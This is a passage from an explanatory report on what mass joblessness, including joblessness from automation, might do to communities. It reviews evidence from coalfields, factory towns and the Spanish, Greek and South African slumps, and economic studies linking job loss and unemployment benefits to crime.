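In the coalfields themselves, the unemployment rate reflected little of the job loss. Christina Beatty and Stephen Fothergill of Sheffield Hallam University found that men's registered unemployment was no higher there in 1991 than in 1981, even though the pits had shed well over 100,000 jobs. Many of the missing men were on sickness benefits, which paid more than unemployment benefits and did not require them to look for work. By the early 2000s, roughly a fifth of working-age men were claiming them in the worst-hit districts, such as Easington in County Durham and Merthyr Tydfil in South Wales. Mining damages people's health,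 and many of the claimants were ill. But men with similar complaints in prosperous southern towns were much more likely to be working, so the lack of jobs must explain a good part of the difference.

Beatty, Fothergill and their colleague Ryan Powell estimated that by 2004, about twenty years after the big closures began, new jobs for men had replaced around 60% of those lost in coal. The retailer Sports Direct now has a warehouse and its headquarters on the site of the pit at Shirebrook in Derbyshire. Some of the adjustment came at women's expense. Fernando Aragón and colleagues found that where mines closed, local manufacturers took on more men and fewer women.

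Most families stayed. Miners who had bought their houses could not sell them for enough to afford to live where there was work, and their relatives were nearby. In 2014 the former coalfields still had about 50 jobs for every 100 residents of working age, compared with 67 in Britain as a whole. Many of the miners' children therefore commute, or work locally for less than their fathers earned.

### American factory towns

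Youngstown, Ohio, lost about 5,000 steel jobs in a single announcement in September 1977, and several more mills closed in the following years. Its population has fallen from about 140,000 in 1970 to about 60,000, so in that sense people did move away, but it took fifty years.

The sociologist William Julius Wilson described the historic Black district on Chicago's South Side, where 69% of men had a job in a typical week in 1950 and only 37% did in 1990. Factories and middle-class residents had left, and Wilson argued that a neighbourhood where people are poor and working is very different from one where they are poor and jobless. The district may be the closest a rich country has come to a community without work. But the people there also faced segregation, bad schools and discrimination by employers, so it is hard to attribute what happened to joblessness alone.

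American manufacturing lost nearly six million jobs in the decade after 2000, partly because of Chinese imports. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared areas whose industries competed with those imports to areas whose industries did not. The surge in imports levelled off around 2010, but in 2019, when national unemployment was under 4%, the exposed areas still had lower employment rates and incomes. Only immigrants and people aged 25 to 39 left in noticeable numbers. People who lost factory jobs usually stopped working, and government payments replaced only a small part of the lost income. Unemployment insurance in the United States normally lasts about six months.

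Using tax and employment records, Autor and colleagues later found that the total number of jobs in the exposed areas recovered after 2010, but that few of the former factory workers got the new jobs. These were mostly in hospitals, schools, shops and restaurants, and went to young people and immigrants entering work for the first time.

Using records for tens of millions of Americans, Raj Chetty and colleagues found that children did worse as adults if the share of employed parents in their community fell while they were growing up. The effect was larger for those who had spent more of their childhood there. It mattered whether other children's parents had jobs, as well as their own.

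### Spain and Greece

Spain's unemployment rate rose from about 8% in 2007 to 26% in 2013, and Greece's from about 8% in 2008 to more than 27%. Among people under 25, the rate passed 55% in both countries. Employment in Spain did not return to its earlier level until about 2023. In 2024 unemployment was still above 10% in Spain and about 10% in Greece.

In Spain and Greece, state support for many unemployed people ran out long before the slump ended. Spanish unemployment benefits lasted up to two years, followed by smaller payments for some. Greece paid about €360 a month for at most a year and had no nationwide minimum income until 2017. Families made up part of the difference. In Greek surveys at the time, about half of households named a pension as their main source of income, which often meant that a grandparent was supporting unemployed adults. Young people stayed in their parents' homes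 or moved back. This kept most people housed and fed, but it relied on pensions earned through earlier decades of paid work, which people in a society without paid work could not keep earning in the same way.

Free movement within the European Union made leaving easier than it had been in Marienthal. More than 400,000 people, many of them graduates, emigrated from Greece, a country of 11 million, within about six years. In Spain, the slump had the benefit of keeping more teenagers in school. Before 2008, many boys had left school early to work for building firms. When those jobs vanished, the share of young people who left school without an upper-secondary qualification fell from about 32% to 22% in six years. Staying in school made sense because most of them could still expect to work eventually.

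### South Africa

South Africa is the best example of mass unemployment that has lasted for decades. Its unemployment rate has been above 20% since the late 1990s and was about a third in 2025. About 40% of working-age adults have a job, and around three-quarters of the unemployed have been looking for a year or more. The causes include apartheid's legacy of bad schools and townships far from jobs, a shrinking mining industry and weak growth. Automation played a small part at most.

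South Africa's government pays a means-tested pension to the old and a smaller grant for children, but until 2020 it gave almost nothing to healthy adults of working age who had used up any unemployment insurance. It then introduced a monthly payment of 350 rand, about $20. Unemployed people mostly live on relatives' money. Stephan Klasen and Ingrid Woolard found that young people without work put off forming their own households and lived with someone who had a wage or a pension, often in rural areas where there was even less work. Cally Ardington and colleagues followed families in one rural district and found that when an older relative began to draw a pension, younger adults became more likely to leave and find work, because the household could now afford the journey and the grandmother could look after the children. A relative's pension can therefore keep young adults at home or help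 them leave, depending on whether there is work elsewhere.

Employment has not recovered, and about 60% of 15-to-24-year-olds in the labour force are unemployed.

### How close these cases come to automation

In Marienthal, Greece, South Africa and 1930s America, both the unemployed and their governments were short of money. An automated economy that produced plenty but paid no wages could afford much more generous support. Hunger and worn-out shoes may have caused some of the listlessness in Marienthal, and in that respect these cases are probably too gloomy a guide to mass unemployment from automation.

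These cases are too hopeful a guide to mass automation in another respect. Recovery came when employers eventually needed people, whether in weapons factories, hospitals or warehouses, or when people found jobs in another country. Near-universal automation would remove most of those jobs. Even when there were jobs elsewhere in a rich country, most displaced workers from the coalfields and factory towns neither moved nor found comparable work.

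Joblessness may be easier to bear when everyone shares it. Jahoda and colleagues suspected that families whose neighbours still had jobs would fall into despair at a higher income than families in Marienthal, because people compare themselves with those around them. They had no comparison town to study, so this was a guess. If it is right, the experience of an unemployed man in a prosperous city is a poor guide to life in a society where hardly anyone works. Marienthal is also a poor guide, because its idleness was partly compulsory. A man could lose his family's income by playing the mouth organ, so he had good reason to do nothing.

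## Does losing a job lead people to commit crime?

Losing a job makes men more likely to commit crimes. In the best studies, men who lose their jobs in mass layoffs become roughly 20 to 40% more likely to get into trouble with the law than similar men who keep theirs. But few men get into trouble with the law to begin with, so the great majority of those laid off never end up in court. Similarly, in Marienthal a few families stole, but most were resigned to their situation.

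Why crime rises matters as much as how much it rises, because different causes need different remedies. A rich automated economy could pay everyone enough to live on, which would remove the need to steal, but the payments would not give people anything to do during the day.

### Four explanations

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people commit crimes when they expect to come out ahead. In a simple version of his model, a man commits a crime if

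G > pS + W

where G is what he gains from it, p is the chance that the police catch him, S is what the punishment would cost him, and W is the legal pay he gives up. Suppose a burglary would bring in 300, the police catch one burglar in ten, and the punishment would be as bad as losing 1,000. The expected punishment is then 100. If the burglary would also cost him 250 in wages, the total cost is 350 and he stays honest. If he loses his job, W falls to zero and the burglary pays.

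In a model where people weigh the gain from a crime against what they would lose if arrested, an unemployed man has less to lose. Crime should therefore rise as soon as his prospects worsen, even if he has savings. Unemployment benefits would give him more to lose only if an arrest would end the payments. Rose (2018), in *The Effects of Job Loss on Crime*, notes that the gain can include pleasure as well as money, so the model can also cover crimes such as drug use, but its clearest prediction is about theft.

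When their income stops, some people may steal or deal drugs because they have no savings or credit to pay for food and rent. Economists call this lack of ready money a liquidity constraint. If it is the main cause, crime should rise most among people with the least savings. Crime should also fall while people receive benefits, jump when the benefits end, and spread to relatives who share the household budget.

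An older explanation for the link between job loss and crime is idle time. Someone at work all day has fewer chances to drink, drive too fast or meet people planning a robbery. If idleness is the main cause, job loss should increase crime more on working days than at weekends, and anything that keeps people out of work longer, including benefits, should increase crime further.

Finally, job loss is distressing. Distress would explain assaults, vandalism and other crimes that bring in no money, and it could start when workers are warned of a layoff, before their pay stops.

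Job loss brings on all four possible causes at once, so a rise in crime after a layoff is not enough to show which one is responsible. Unemployment benefits help to separate them because they give people money but leave them idle.

### Mass layoffs in Brazil

Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio (2022), in *The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil*, linked the job records of all male workers in Brazil's formal (officially registered) economy to criminal cases filed between 2009 and 2017. The court files identify people only by name, so they kept only men whose full name was unique in the country, as it is for about half of adults. They defined a mass layoff as a firm with at least 15 workers dismissing a third or more of them within a year. They matched each man who lost his job to one of the same age, pay, sector, state and time in the job at a firm that had no mass layoff,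 and followed both for up to four years.

Before the layoffs, courts prosecuted about 52 in every 10,000 of the displaced men each year. The layoffs raised that by about 12, or 23%. Prosecutions for economic crimes such as theft, robbery and drug trafficking rose 43%, and those for violent crimes rose 17%. Robbery prosecutions rose 91% and homicide prosecutions 32%.

Police might watch unemployed men more closely, which would raise prosecutions even if the men committed no more crime. Britto and colleagues therefore looked separately at men caught in the act, where officers have less discretion. Those cases rose by 134%, partly because robbers and drug dealers are the offenders police most often catch that way.

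The increase lasted all four years, although by the end the men's employment had largely recovered, to 13% below the comparison group's. The effect on first-time offending was largest in the first year and slowly shrank, while the effect on repeat offending grew over time. Some men seem to have started committing crimes when they lost their jobs and then carried on, so finding work again a few years later may not undo the damage.

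Britto and colleagues used an algorithm to find which traits best predicted how much losing a job increased crime. The effect was much larger for men who were young or recently hired than for older men with long service, while education, pay and the local murder rate made little difference. Severance pay in Brazil grows with time in the job, so recently hired men have the least to live on. This is consistent with men turning to crime because they are short of money, though young men also commit more crime to begin with.

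Crime also rose by 18% among sons who lived with a parent who lost a job. The sons' own employment did not change, so they had no more free time and no less to lose from being caught, but their household had less money and perhaps more tension. Crime did not change significantly among brothers and male partners.

### When benefits start and stop

Brazilian unemployment benefits replace about 80% of a worker's pay for three to five months. A worker who has claimed them can claim again only if the two layoffs are at least 16 months apart.

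Britto and colleagues used this rule to compare about 270,000 men who fell within 60 days of the 16-month eligibility cutoff. Men just over it were 57 percentage points more likely to receive benefits, and 21% fewer of them were prosecuted in the first six months. For the men who received benefits only because of the rule, this implies a fall of about 37%, enough to cancel the rise in crime from losing a job. The estimate is imprecise. If benefits had no effect, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in twelve (p = 8.3%). Among men under 30, the fall was 30% and the evidence is somewhat stronger. There was no clear effect among older men.

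The difference disappeared as soon as the payments stopped. Britto and colleagues studied a separate sample of 3.2 million men who had used up their benefits. Arrests of men caught committing a crime rose 36% right after the last payment, and 55% among younger men. This is stronger evidence than the cutoff comparison because the sample is much larger and the increase comes in the month when the money runs out. The men knew in advance when the payments would end, but they had not saved enough to support themselves afterward.

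These results are hard to explain if idle time is the main cause. Men who just qualified for benefits worked 39% fewer months in the first half-year and stayed unemployed 25% longer, presumably because the payments let them be choosier about jobs. They had more free time and committed less crime. Having less to lose does not explain the result either. A man lost his benefits if he took a new formal job but kept them if the police arrested him, so the payments made honest work less attractive without giving him more to lose from an arrest.

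The remaining explanations are lack of money and distress. Lack of money cannot explain all of the increase, because crimes that bring no profit also rose. Homicides unconnected to any other charge rose 28%, and prosecutions for disobeying an official order rose 44%. But the two explanations overlap, since running out of money is distressing. The cutoff comparison cannot show whether benefits reduced crime by covering people's expenses or by easing their distress.

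### Norway, Denmark and Washington State

Researchers have also studied this question in Norway and Denmark, which have generous welfare. In *Job Displacement and Crime*, Rege, Skardhamar and colleagues studied 361,385 Norwegian men aged 18 to 40 who had been in their jobs for at least two years, and compared those who left plants during mass layoffs with those at stable plants. Bennett and Ouazad (2016), in *Job Displacement and Crime*, made a similar comparison for long-serving Danish workers, all men born between 1945 and 1960, who lost jobs in the early 1990s. In Washington State, Rose followed people with criminal records and compared those who lost their jobs with co-workers who kept theirs.

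| Place | Measure of crime | Rate before or without job loss | Increase after job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Prosecuted in a year | 0.52% | 0.12 points (23%) |
| Norway | Charged in a year | 1.96% | 0.38 points (about 20%) |
| Denmark | Convicted in a year | 1.33% | 0.52 points (about 39%) |
| Washington, people with records | Any offence within three years | about 25% | about 7 points (about 30%) |

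The percentage increases are easier to compare than the percentage-point increases, since a charge is much easier to incur than a conviction. They are surprisingly similar, given that Norway's unemployment rate was 2.5% in 2007 and that for much of the period it paid unemployed people about two-thirds of their past earnings for up to three years. Generous benefits and plentiful jobs evidently do not remove the effect.

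In Norway, property crime rose more than other types of crime, by about 60% in the year of the layoff. Norwegian records give the date of each offence, so researchers can test directly whether idle time leads to crime. Drink, drug and serious traffic offences rose mainly from Monday to Friday, when the men would otherwise have been at work. Property crime rose about equally on working days and at weekends, which suggests that men stole for the money. The rise in violent crime also differed little between working days and weekends, but Rege and colleagues point out that more potential victims may be around at weekends.

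Violent offences had already risen in the year before the recorded layoff. Norwegian employers usually have to give three months' notice, so men may have been reacting to news of the layoff. Employers may also have used layoffs to get rid of men who had been in trouble. When Rege and colleagues dropped everyone charged in that earlier year, the estimate for the year of the layoff shrank by 18%, so employers' choice of whom to lay off cannot explain most of the estimated increase.

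The extra crime in Denmark was also mainly property crime, which rose by 0.38 percentage points, about a quarter of the average for the whole population. The effect was about three times as large for single men as for men with partners, perhaps because a partner's wage can support the household. Men with no more than a high-school education accounted for most of the increase. According to Bennett and Ouazad's shorter account, *Relationship between job displacement and crime*, crime did not rise among university graduates. The effect was also twice as large in the most unequal quarter of municipalities as in the least unequal, perhaps because living near richer people makes a loss harder to bear, or simply because there is more to steal.

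### Why benefits did less in Denmark

Bennett and Ouazad's later paper, *Job Displacement, Unemployment, and Crime* (2018), used changes in the benefit formula to separate the effect of lost wages from the effect of benefits. Higher benefits did not significantly offset the rise in crime from lost wages. At the end of 1993, Denmark passed a law that shortened the duration of benefits and required claimants to take part in activities such as training. Claimants committed less crime while on these "active" benefits than while on "passive" ones, which had no such requirement, and crime spiked when their eligibility ran out.

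The Danish results most likely differ from the Brazilian ones because the Brazilian men were poorer without the extra money. At the Brazilian cutoff, men who had been dismissed twice in quick succession got either most of their old pay or almost nothing. The Danish men got either somewhat more or somewhat less money. They were in their thirties and forties, had held steady jobs and could fall back on social assistance. Extra money does little to keep someone who can already pay the rent from stealing. Training can still help, because it takes up the day and may get people back to work sooner. The Norwegian results on working days support the idea that idleness matters more once basic needs are covered.

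Danish evidence on poorer groups supports this reading. Dustmann, Landerso and Andersen (2024), in *Refugee Benefit Cuts*, studied a 2002 reform that sharply reduced payments to refugees. More of them found work, but only for a short time, while poverty and crimes committed to get by rose. *Active labor market policy reduced crime in Denmark*, a summary from the labour economics institute IZA, reports that crime fell strongly among young unemployed Danes when the government made more of them work for their benefits. The review *Active labor market policies and crime* warns that good programmes of this kind can delay a return to ordinary work, and that measures aimed directly at crime are likely to reduce it more.

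Money helped much more in Washington than in Denmark. The state caps weekly benefits, so Rose could compare people whose past pay put them just below and just above the cap. A 10% higher benefit reduced reoffending by about 5% over the next nine months. Former prisoners have few savings, so this result also fits the idea that money matters most to those who have least. In the 1970s, however, researchers in Texas and Georgia gave unemployment payments to randomly chosen ex-prisoners and saw no overall fall in reoffending. The payments greatly reduced how much they worked, and later analysts concluded that the extra idle time had cancelled out the benefit of the money.

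### Credit and gangs in Medellín

Medellín, Colombia, is a useful place to test whether people turn to crime when they have less to lose, because gangs there offer an alternative career. Banco de la República, the country's central bank, reports that police arrested 12% of the city's young men at some point between 2006 and 2015. In *Job Loss, Credit and Crime in Colombia*, Khanna, Medina and colleagues (2021) linked job and arrest records and found that mass layoffs led to more arrests of laid-off workers and their relatives. The effect was strongest for property crimes and for young men.

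Two findings help to explain why arrests rise after people lose their jobs. Arrests rose less among people who gained better access to credit after a banking reform, as one would expect if lack of cash drove them to crime. Khanna and colleagues found that arrests also rose less among workers whose industries were booming. Workers who expect a new job soon have more to lose from an arrest, though they may also be less worried and get paid sooner.

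A study from Colombia gives better evidence that people weigh legal against illegal work. Some Colombian benefits go only to poor people without a formal job, which makes formal work less worthwhile. In *Formal Employment and Organized Crime*, Khanna, Medina and colleagues compared people on either side of the poverty-score cutoff for eligibility. Those who qualified were less likely to hold formal jobs and more likely to be arrested for organised crime, but no more likely to be arrested for impulsive crimes. A benefit that people lose when they take a formal job can therefore push some of them towards gangs even as it relieves their poverty. A payment that continued whether or not they worked would avoid this problem.

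### Violence at home

Britto and colleagues left domestic violence out of their main study because Brazilian judges often keep those cases secret. The three economists then studied it with Sonia Bhalotra, adding records from women's shelters and from health workers, who must report suspected abuse. Domestic violence rose by about a third when men lost their jobs, and by more than half when women did. The rise after women's job losses counts against the popular theory that men turn violent because they lose their status as breadwinners.

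Benefits reduced other crimes but not domestic violence. Using the same 16-month cutoff, Bhalotra and colleagues found no less violence while men were receiving payments, and more after the payments ended. Their explanation is that the money eases the strain at home, but men who get it stay out of work longer and spend more time around their partners. When the money stops, many are still at home and the household is poor again.

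In Washington, domestic violence charges roughly doubled after layoffs, but higher benefits reduced them. The contrast with Brazil may come from how long benefits kept people at home. Qualifying for benefits in Brazil lengthened unemployment by 25%, whereas a 10% higher payment in Washington lengthened it by only about 2%. If Bhalotra and colleagues are right that lost income and time at home together both cause domestic violence, an income guarantee in a society without paid work would relieve only the first, because couples would be at home together permanently.

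### Small effects and large numbers of people

Individual job losses explain little of the crime in a normal economy. Rege and colleagues calculated that if a tenth of Norway's 500,000 working men under 40 lost their jobs each year, police would charge about 800 more people a year, roughly 1% of all those charged. In Rose's data, 80% of the people arrested had no earnings from a job in the quarter of their arrest, and most had rarely worked even before their first arrest.

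If all 500,000 of those Norwegian men lost their jobs at once, the same estimates would imply about 8,000 extra men charged over six years, in a country that charges about 84,000 people every year. That increase is small, but it is probably far too low as a forecast for mass automation, because the Norwegian estimate is an average that includes men who found another job immediately, and it comes from one of the tightest labour markets in Europe.

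Layoff studies leave out people who were never hired, which is a serious gap because the young react most strongly to losing work. Research by Bell and others, cited by Rege and colleagues, found that people who leave school during a recession are significantly more likely to turn to a life of crime than those who leave in good times. It is also unclear how displaced office workers would react. In Denmark, university graduates who lost their jobs did not turn to crime, but in Brazil education made no difference to the effect of job loss.

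Payments in these studies were also temporary. Arrests jumped when Brazilian benefits ran out, which suggests that a permanent income might prevent a good deal of theft, and the cash experiments described later test this more directly. These studies all compare people who lost their jobs with people nearby who kept theirs, so they don't measure changes that affect everyone when a town loses its jobs, such as fewer residents owning things worth stealing.

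## Does crime rise when a whole society loses work?

Crime tends to rise in places where unemployment rises, but it has often fallen when unemployment jumped across a whole country. In the United States, homicides fell during the 1930s and thefts fell after 2008. Predictions of crime in an automated economy depend on how much weight the forecaster gives each pattern.

Layoff studies can't show whether crime rises when a whole society loses work, because they miss effects that reach everyone in a town. Economists compare crime rates across areas to capture those effects too.

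### States and counties where unemployment rose

Raphael and Winter-Ebmer (2001), in *Identifying the Effect of Unemployment on Crime*, compared American states from the 1970s to the 1990s. Because high crime can itself raise unemployment by driving employers away, they also looked at job losses caused by outside events, such as cuts in a state's military contracts and swings in the oil price, which hit some states much harder than others. Each extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with 1.6% to 5% more property crime, depending on the method. The evidence for violent crime was much weaker. The economist Lin, who also allowed for crime affecting unemployment, found a 4% to 6% increase in property crime per point and no significant effect on violent crime.

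Young men with little education commit most crimes, so their job prospects should affect crime rates more than other people's. In *Crime Rates and Local Labor Market Opportunities in the United States*, Gould, Weinberg and Mustard (2002) followed 705 counties from 1979 to 1997 and measured unemployment and wages among men without a college education. Each additional percentage point of unemployment in this group was associated with about 2.3% more property crime and 1.3% more violent crime. The property crime figure fell to 1.7% when they used only job losses caused by outside factors, and to 1.3% when they accounted for arrest rates and police budgets in a smaller set of counties. In both tests, the effect on violent crime could have been due to chance.

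Wages explained more of the long-run trend than unemployment did. A 10% fall in these men's wages was associated with about 5% more property crime and 11% more violent crime. Their wages fell 20% between 1979 and 1997, enough to account for more than half of the rise in crime, adjusted for changes in the population's age, sex and race. Their unemployment rate was the same in 1997 as in 1979, so it explains none of that rise. These results suggest that crime would increase even if automation cut wages rather than jobs.

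### Robots and arrests

Liang, Sabia and Dave (2025), in *Robots and Crime*, were the first to estimate how industrial robots affected crime in the United States. They compared counties with different exposure to robots between 1993 and 2010. They predicted each county's exposure from its industries in 1975 and the robots that nine European countries later installed in those industries. They used European data because companies there buy robots as the technology improves, regardless of conditions in American counties.

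Between 2004 and 2010, one extra robot per thousand workers raised arrests for property crime by 4% to 5%. Arrests for car theft rose by about 15%, and arrests for burglary and other theft by less than 4%. There was no clear effect on violent crime. Liang and colleagues estimated a 1.2% rise in property arrests for the whole period from 1993, for which they had data only on European robots. Most of the rise came soon after the robots arrived, and by the fourth year it had shrunk by more than two-thirds.

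Several checks support the finding that robots raised arrests. Arrests can rise because police work harder, but the crimes that victims reported showed a similar pattern. The spread of robots across counties in the 2000s did not predict arrests in the 1970s and 1980s, as it would have if a long-standing trend explained the result. The effect was larger outside the car industry than within it. After 2010, robots no longer reduced employment or raised arrests, which fits the idea that they had raised arrests through job losses.

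The number of extra crimes was small. Liang and colleagues estimate one additional property arrest for roughly every 60 workers displaced, but their main figures for 1993 to 2010, of 0.059 more arrests and 11.3 fewer jobs per thousand adults, imply closer to one for every 190. They estimate that the extra arrests nationally from 2004 to 2010 totaled about 47,000 and cost $322 million, at an average of $6,815 per property crime. That is too low, because most thefts never lead to an arrest. Victims report only about a third of property crimes to the police, according to Doleac's *Why Crime Matters, and What to Do about It* (2024). But even ten times that sum, spread over seven years, would be a tiny fraction of the $4.7 trillion or more that crime costs Americans every year.

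Two studies of China reach opposite results, and nobody has explained why. Liang and colleagues report that Fang and Miao (2025) found crime fell in places that adopted more robots, because workers with little schooling got better job opportunities. Zhang and Zhang (2023) used similar data for the same years and found more violence, theft and fraud in such places.

Economists also disagree about what robots did to jobs in China. Ma, Yu and Zhang (2025), in *Can Robotization Save Jobs from Slowbalization?*, found that robots helped preserve local employment when exports slowed, while Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2025) found that less-educated workers lost jobs and pay. Robots could raise crime where they destroy jobs and lower it where they create them. Job loss does seem to raise crime in China. Ma, Pan and Xu (2025), in *The Criminogenic Consequence of Export Slowdown*, measured crime from millions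 of court judgments and linked the export slowdown to higher crime.

### What happened in the 1930s and after 2008

The American unemployment rate rose by more than 20 percentage points between 1929 and 1933. If the area estimates held for a whole country, crime should have risen enormously.

The Great Depression brought no lasting rise in homicide in the United States. The criminologist Barry Latzer, in the Los Angeles Times' *Do hard times spark more crime?* (2014), notes that in 1933 the national homicide rate reached its highest point of the century up to then. According to a version of the article in the Portland Press Herald, the rate then fell 20% between 1934 and 1937, and kept falling when the economy slumped again. *Homicide Rates and Mortality Trends* (Adler, 2017) puts the fall between 1929 and 1940 at 29.5%. The fall started well before 1933 in several big cities, and by that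 year the rate was already down by about a third in New Orleans and Detroit. Part of the national rise to 1933 may come from how officials compiled the figures, which did not cover every state until Texas joined that year.

A study of the years 1932 to 1998, summarised by the US Office of Justice Programs, found instead that murder rates were higher when the economy was worse, and that killings of police officers peaked in the 1930s. It separated the economy's effect from other influences, such as the size of the prison population, so hard times could have raised the murder rate while something else lowered it by more.

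Much less is known about theft, the crime that the area studies link most firmly to unemployment. The FBI began collecting reports from police forces in 1930, and many cities joined only later. In City Journal's *Crime and the Great Recession*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson wrote that studies of local police records and of individuals generally found less crime during the Depression, but he warned that the national statistics were not very useful.

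The statistics after 2008 are much better. Unemployment in the United States doubled from about 5% to nearly 10%, and crime fell. In 2009 alone, the robbery rate dropped 8% and the car theft rate 17%. Crime had been falling since the early 1990s, and the recession may have slowed that decline, but probably not by as much as the area studies suggest. If each point of unemployment raises property crime by 2.3%, as they found, five more points should have added almost 12%. The property crime rate actually fell by about 10% between 2007 and 2010. For the area studies' estimate to hold, it would have had to fall by about a fifth without the recession, faster than in any three years of the long decline.

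Other countries with very high unemployment show no simple pattern either. Spanish police recorded about 52 offences per thousand people in 2008 and 46 in 2013, while unemployment climbed to 26%. South Africa has one of the highest murder rates in the world, but the rate roughly halved between the mid-1990s and 2011, when unemployment was mostly above 20%.

### Why crime did not soar

Governments gave unemployed people money in both slumps. In *Striking at the Roots of Crime*, the most detailed study of how this affected crime in the 1930s, Johnson, Kantor and Fishback (2007) compared 81 large American cities from 1930 to 1940. Average relief spending in big cities rose from $1.54 per resident in 1930 to $19.70 in 1934, in 1935 prices, but the increase varied widely between cities. After allowing for police spending, local employment, retail sales, Prohibition and the weather, they found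 that 10% more relief was associated with about 1.5% less property crime.

Relief may have offset much of the effect of lost jobs on property crime. Johnson and colleagues estimated that each extra dollar of relief per resident was associated with 13.6 fewer property crimes per 100,000 people, and each one-point fall in a state's employment index (1929 = 100) with about 16 more. At those rates, the 24% fall in jobs outside farming by 1933 would add about 380 crimes per 100,000 people, and the rise in relief by 1934 would remove about 250, or roughly two-thirds as many. This calculation is rough, and the relief estimate is uncertain. When Johnson and colleagues used only changes in relief with an outside cause, such as extremely wet months that stopped outdoor work projects, the estimated effect on total property crime was larger but too imprecise to rule out chance.

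Preventing one theft through relief spending cost about $93,000 in 2000 prices, many times the harm that an average theft does. The case for relief was that it fed people, and lower crime was a by-product.

Jobs on public projects (work relief) appeared to cut crime more than handouts (direct relief) did. The fall in property crime associated with a dollar of work relief was 2.6 times as large as that for a dollar of direct relief, whose apparent effect could have been due to chance. Johnson and colleagues suggest that work left people less time to commit crimes. But direct relief generally went to groups such as widows and old people, who rarely steal, and not to able-bodied men. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a job would have done more than cash to keep an unemployed 25-year-old man from crime. In the smaller group of 35 cities with complete records, the two kinds of relief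 appeared about equally effective.

After 2008, Congress extended unemployment benefits to as long as 99 weeks in the worst-hit states. This may help explain why thefts did not rise, since Brazilian men committed less crime while they were receiving benefits.

Having more people at home probably also deters burglars. Wilson mentions a theory that families in the Depression became closer and kept teenagers under constant watch. The pandemic offers better evidence. According to Doleac, homes became harder to break into in 2020 because people were in them, while parked cars became easier to steal. Homicides jumped, possibly because there were fewer witnesses on the streets. Unemployment reached almost 15% that spring, but lockdowns and emergency payments came at the same time, so the effect of joblessness itself is hard to isolate.

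Poverty can reduce violence by limiting what people can afford. Adler argues that Americans in the 1930s had less money for alcohol, nights out and guns. In New Orleans, deaths from cirrhosis fell 35% between 1929 and 1940 even though alcohol became legal again in 1933, and gun killings fell 64%, which accounts for nearly all of the city's drop in homicide. Fewer people were moving to the cities to look for work, so there were also fewer young single men there. He cites modern research in which a one-point rise in unemployment was associated with 1.9% fewer homicides. The argument is persuasive about timing, but the evidence on gun prices is thin. If he is right, violence might not fall in an automated economy that gave people a decent income without work, because they could still afford alcohol and guns.

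Adler is rightly sceptical of two better-known explanations for the fall in homicide. The repeal of Prohibition cannot have started it, because homicide was already falling in many cities before repeal. The historian Randolph Roth attributes the fall to Franklin Roosevelt restoring faith in government, but it also began before Roosevelt took office. In New Orleans, the fall was mostly in killings among Black residents, almost none of whom Louisiana allowed to vote.

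Prisons and policing matter more for the recent period. Wilson attributed a quarter or more of the long decline in crime to locking up more people. But Canada's crime fell by about as much with little change in imprisonment, so he also pointed to better policing, less lead in children's blood and less cocaine use. None of these has much to do with unemployment, and a country that entered mass automation without them could see a different result.

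The age of the population matters too, since young people commit most crimes. In the counties Gould and colleagues studied, changes in age, sex and race explain much of the fall in crime during the 1990s. Rich countries are now older than they were in either slump, which should hold down the total number of crimes, though we can't infer from this how a jobless 20-year-old would behave.

Finally, there may be less to steal in a slump. Gould and colleagues found that property crime was about 5% higher when a state's income per person was 10% higher, holding wages and unemployment among less-educated men constant. For the 1930s, Johnson and colleagues found no clear link between property crime and either retail sales or the number of well-off residents. The explanation is plausible for modern America but has little support for the Depression.

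### Twenty more points of unemployment

Suppose automation added 20 points to the unemployment rate, about as much as the Depression did. If 20% of men lost their jobs and each became 23% more likely to offend, as layoff research in Brazil found, crime would rise by 0.20 × 23%, or 4.6%. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that these men had been committing a fifth of all crimes, and people in steady work usually commit less than their share. The Brazilian figure for economic crimes alone is 43%, which would mean an 8.6% rise in those crimes.

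The area studies produce much larger estimates. If property crime rises 2.3% for each percentage-point rise in unemployment, a 20-point rise would mean 46% more property crime. The table shows how much the projected increase depends on the estimate used.

| Estimate | Extra property crime per point | For 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, 1993–2010 (Liang and colleagues) | about 1% (arrests, per point off the employment rate) | about 20% |
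| Less-educated men, allowing for policing (Gould and colleagues) | 1.3% | 26% |
| Less-educated men, main estimate (Gould and colleagues) | 2.3% | 46% |
| American states (Raphael and Winter-Ebmer) | 1.6–5% | 32–100% |
| Outside causes of unemployment (Lin) | 4–6% | 80–120% |

Much of the gap between 5% and 46% comes from who is included. The layoff figure covers only men who lost a steady job, not their sons or the people who were already out of work, who made up most of those arrested in Washington State. A weak local economy makes it harder for all of them to find work, and the area figures include their crimes.

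Many people also move in and out of unemployment. If a typical spell lasts six months, a 20-point rise in the unemployment rate means that about 40% of workers lose a job during the year. Automation might instead keep the same people out of work for years, so fewer would be laid off but each would be poor for much longer. Neither kind of study can show whether many short spells or fewer long ones would be worse for crime.

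Some of the gap may have causes other than joblessness, since declining towns often cut their police budgets or see drug markets grow. Gould and colleagues' estimate fell by almost half when they controlled for policing in the smaller set of counties.

Neither answer is a forecast. Unemployment among less-educated men moved by only about 3 points over the long swings in Gould and colleagues' data, and a 20-point rise is nearly seven times as large. Even the arithmetic becomes unreliable at that size, since adding 2.3% twenty times gives 46%, while compounding it, as their formula does, gives almost 60%. The area studies also remove whatever happened across the whole country in a given year. This keeps national trends from distorting the results, but it hides the ways a national slump affects crime everywhere at once, such as through longer unemployment benefits, fewer people in bars and more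 people at home. The 2008 recession suggests that these national effects can offset the local effect of a 5-point rise in unemployment, but nobody knows whether they could offset that of a 20-point rise.

The layoff studies have the opposite weakness, because most of the men in them could expect to work again, which gave them something to lose. Near-universal automation would take that expectation away from most people, including those who had never broken the law.

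In past slumps, people without jobs lived among neighbours who were also getting poorer. If automation made a country rich while wages collapsed, there would be far more to steal and many more people with little legal income. Gould and colleagues found that higher average income and lower wages for less-educated men were each associated with more property crime. On that evidence, such an economy would have more theft than a slump with the same unemployment rate, unless a good part of the new wealth reached people without jobs.

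## What does joblessness do to marriage and births?

In Denmark, losing a job raised crime about three times as much among single men as among men with partners, so whether jobless men still find partners matters to other people as well. American evidence suggests that many would not, because fewer couples have married or more have divorced where men's jobs or pay have declined. The effect on births is less consistent and depends heavily on which partner loses work and at what age.

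### Why it matters who loses the job

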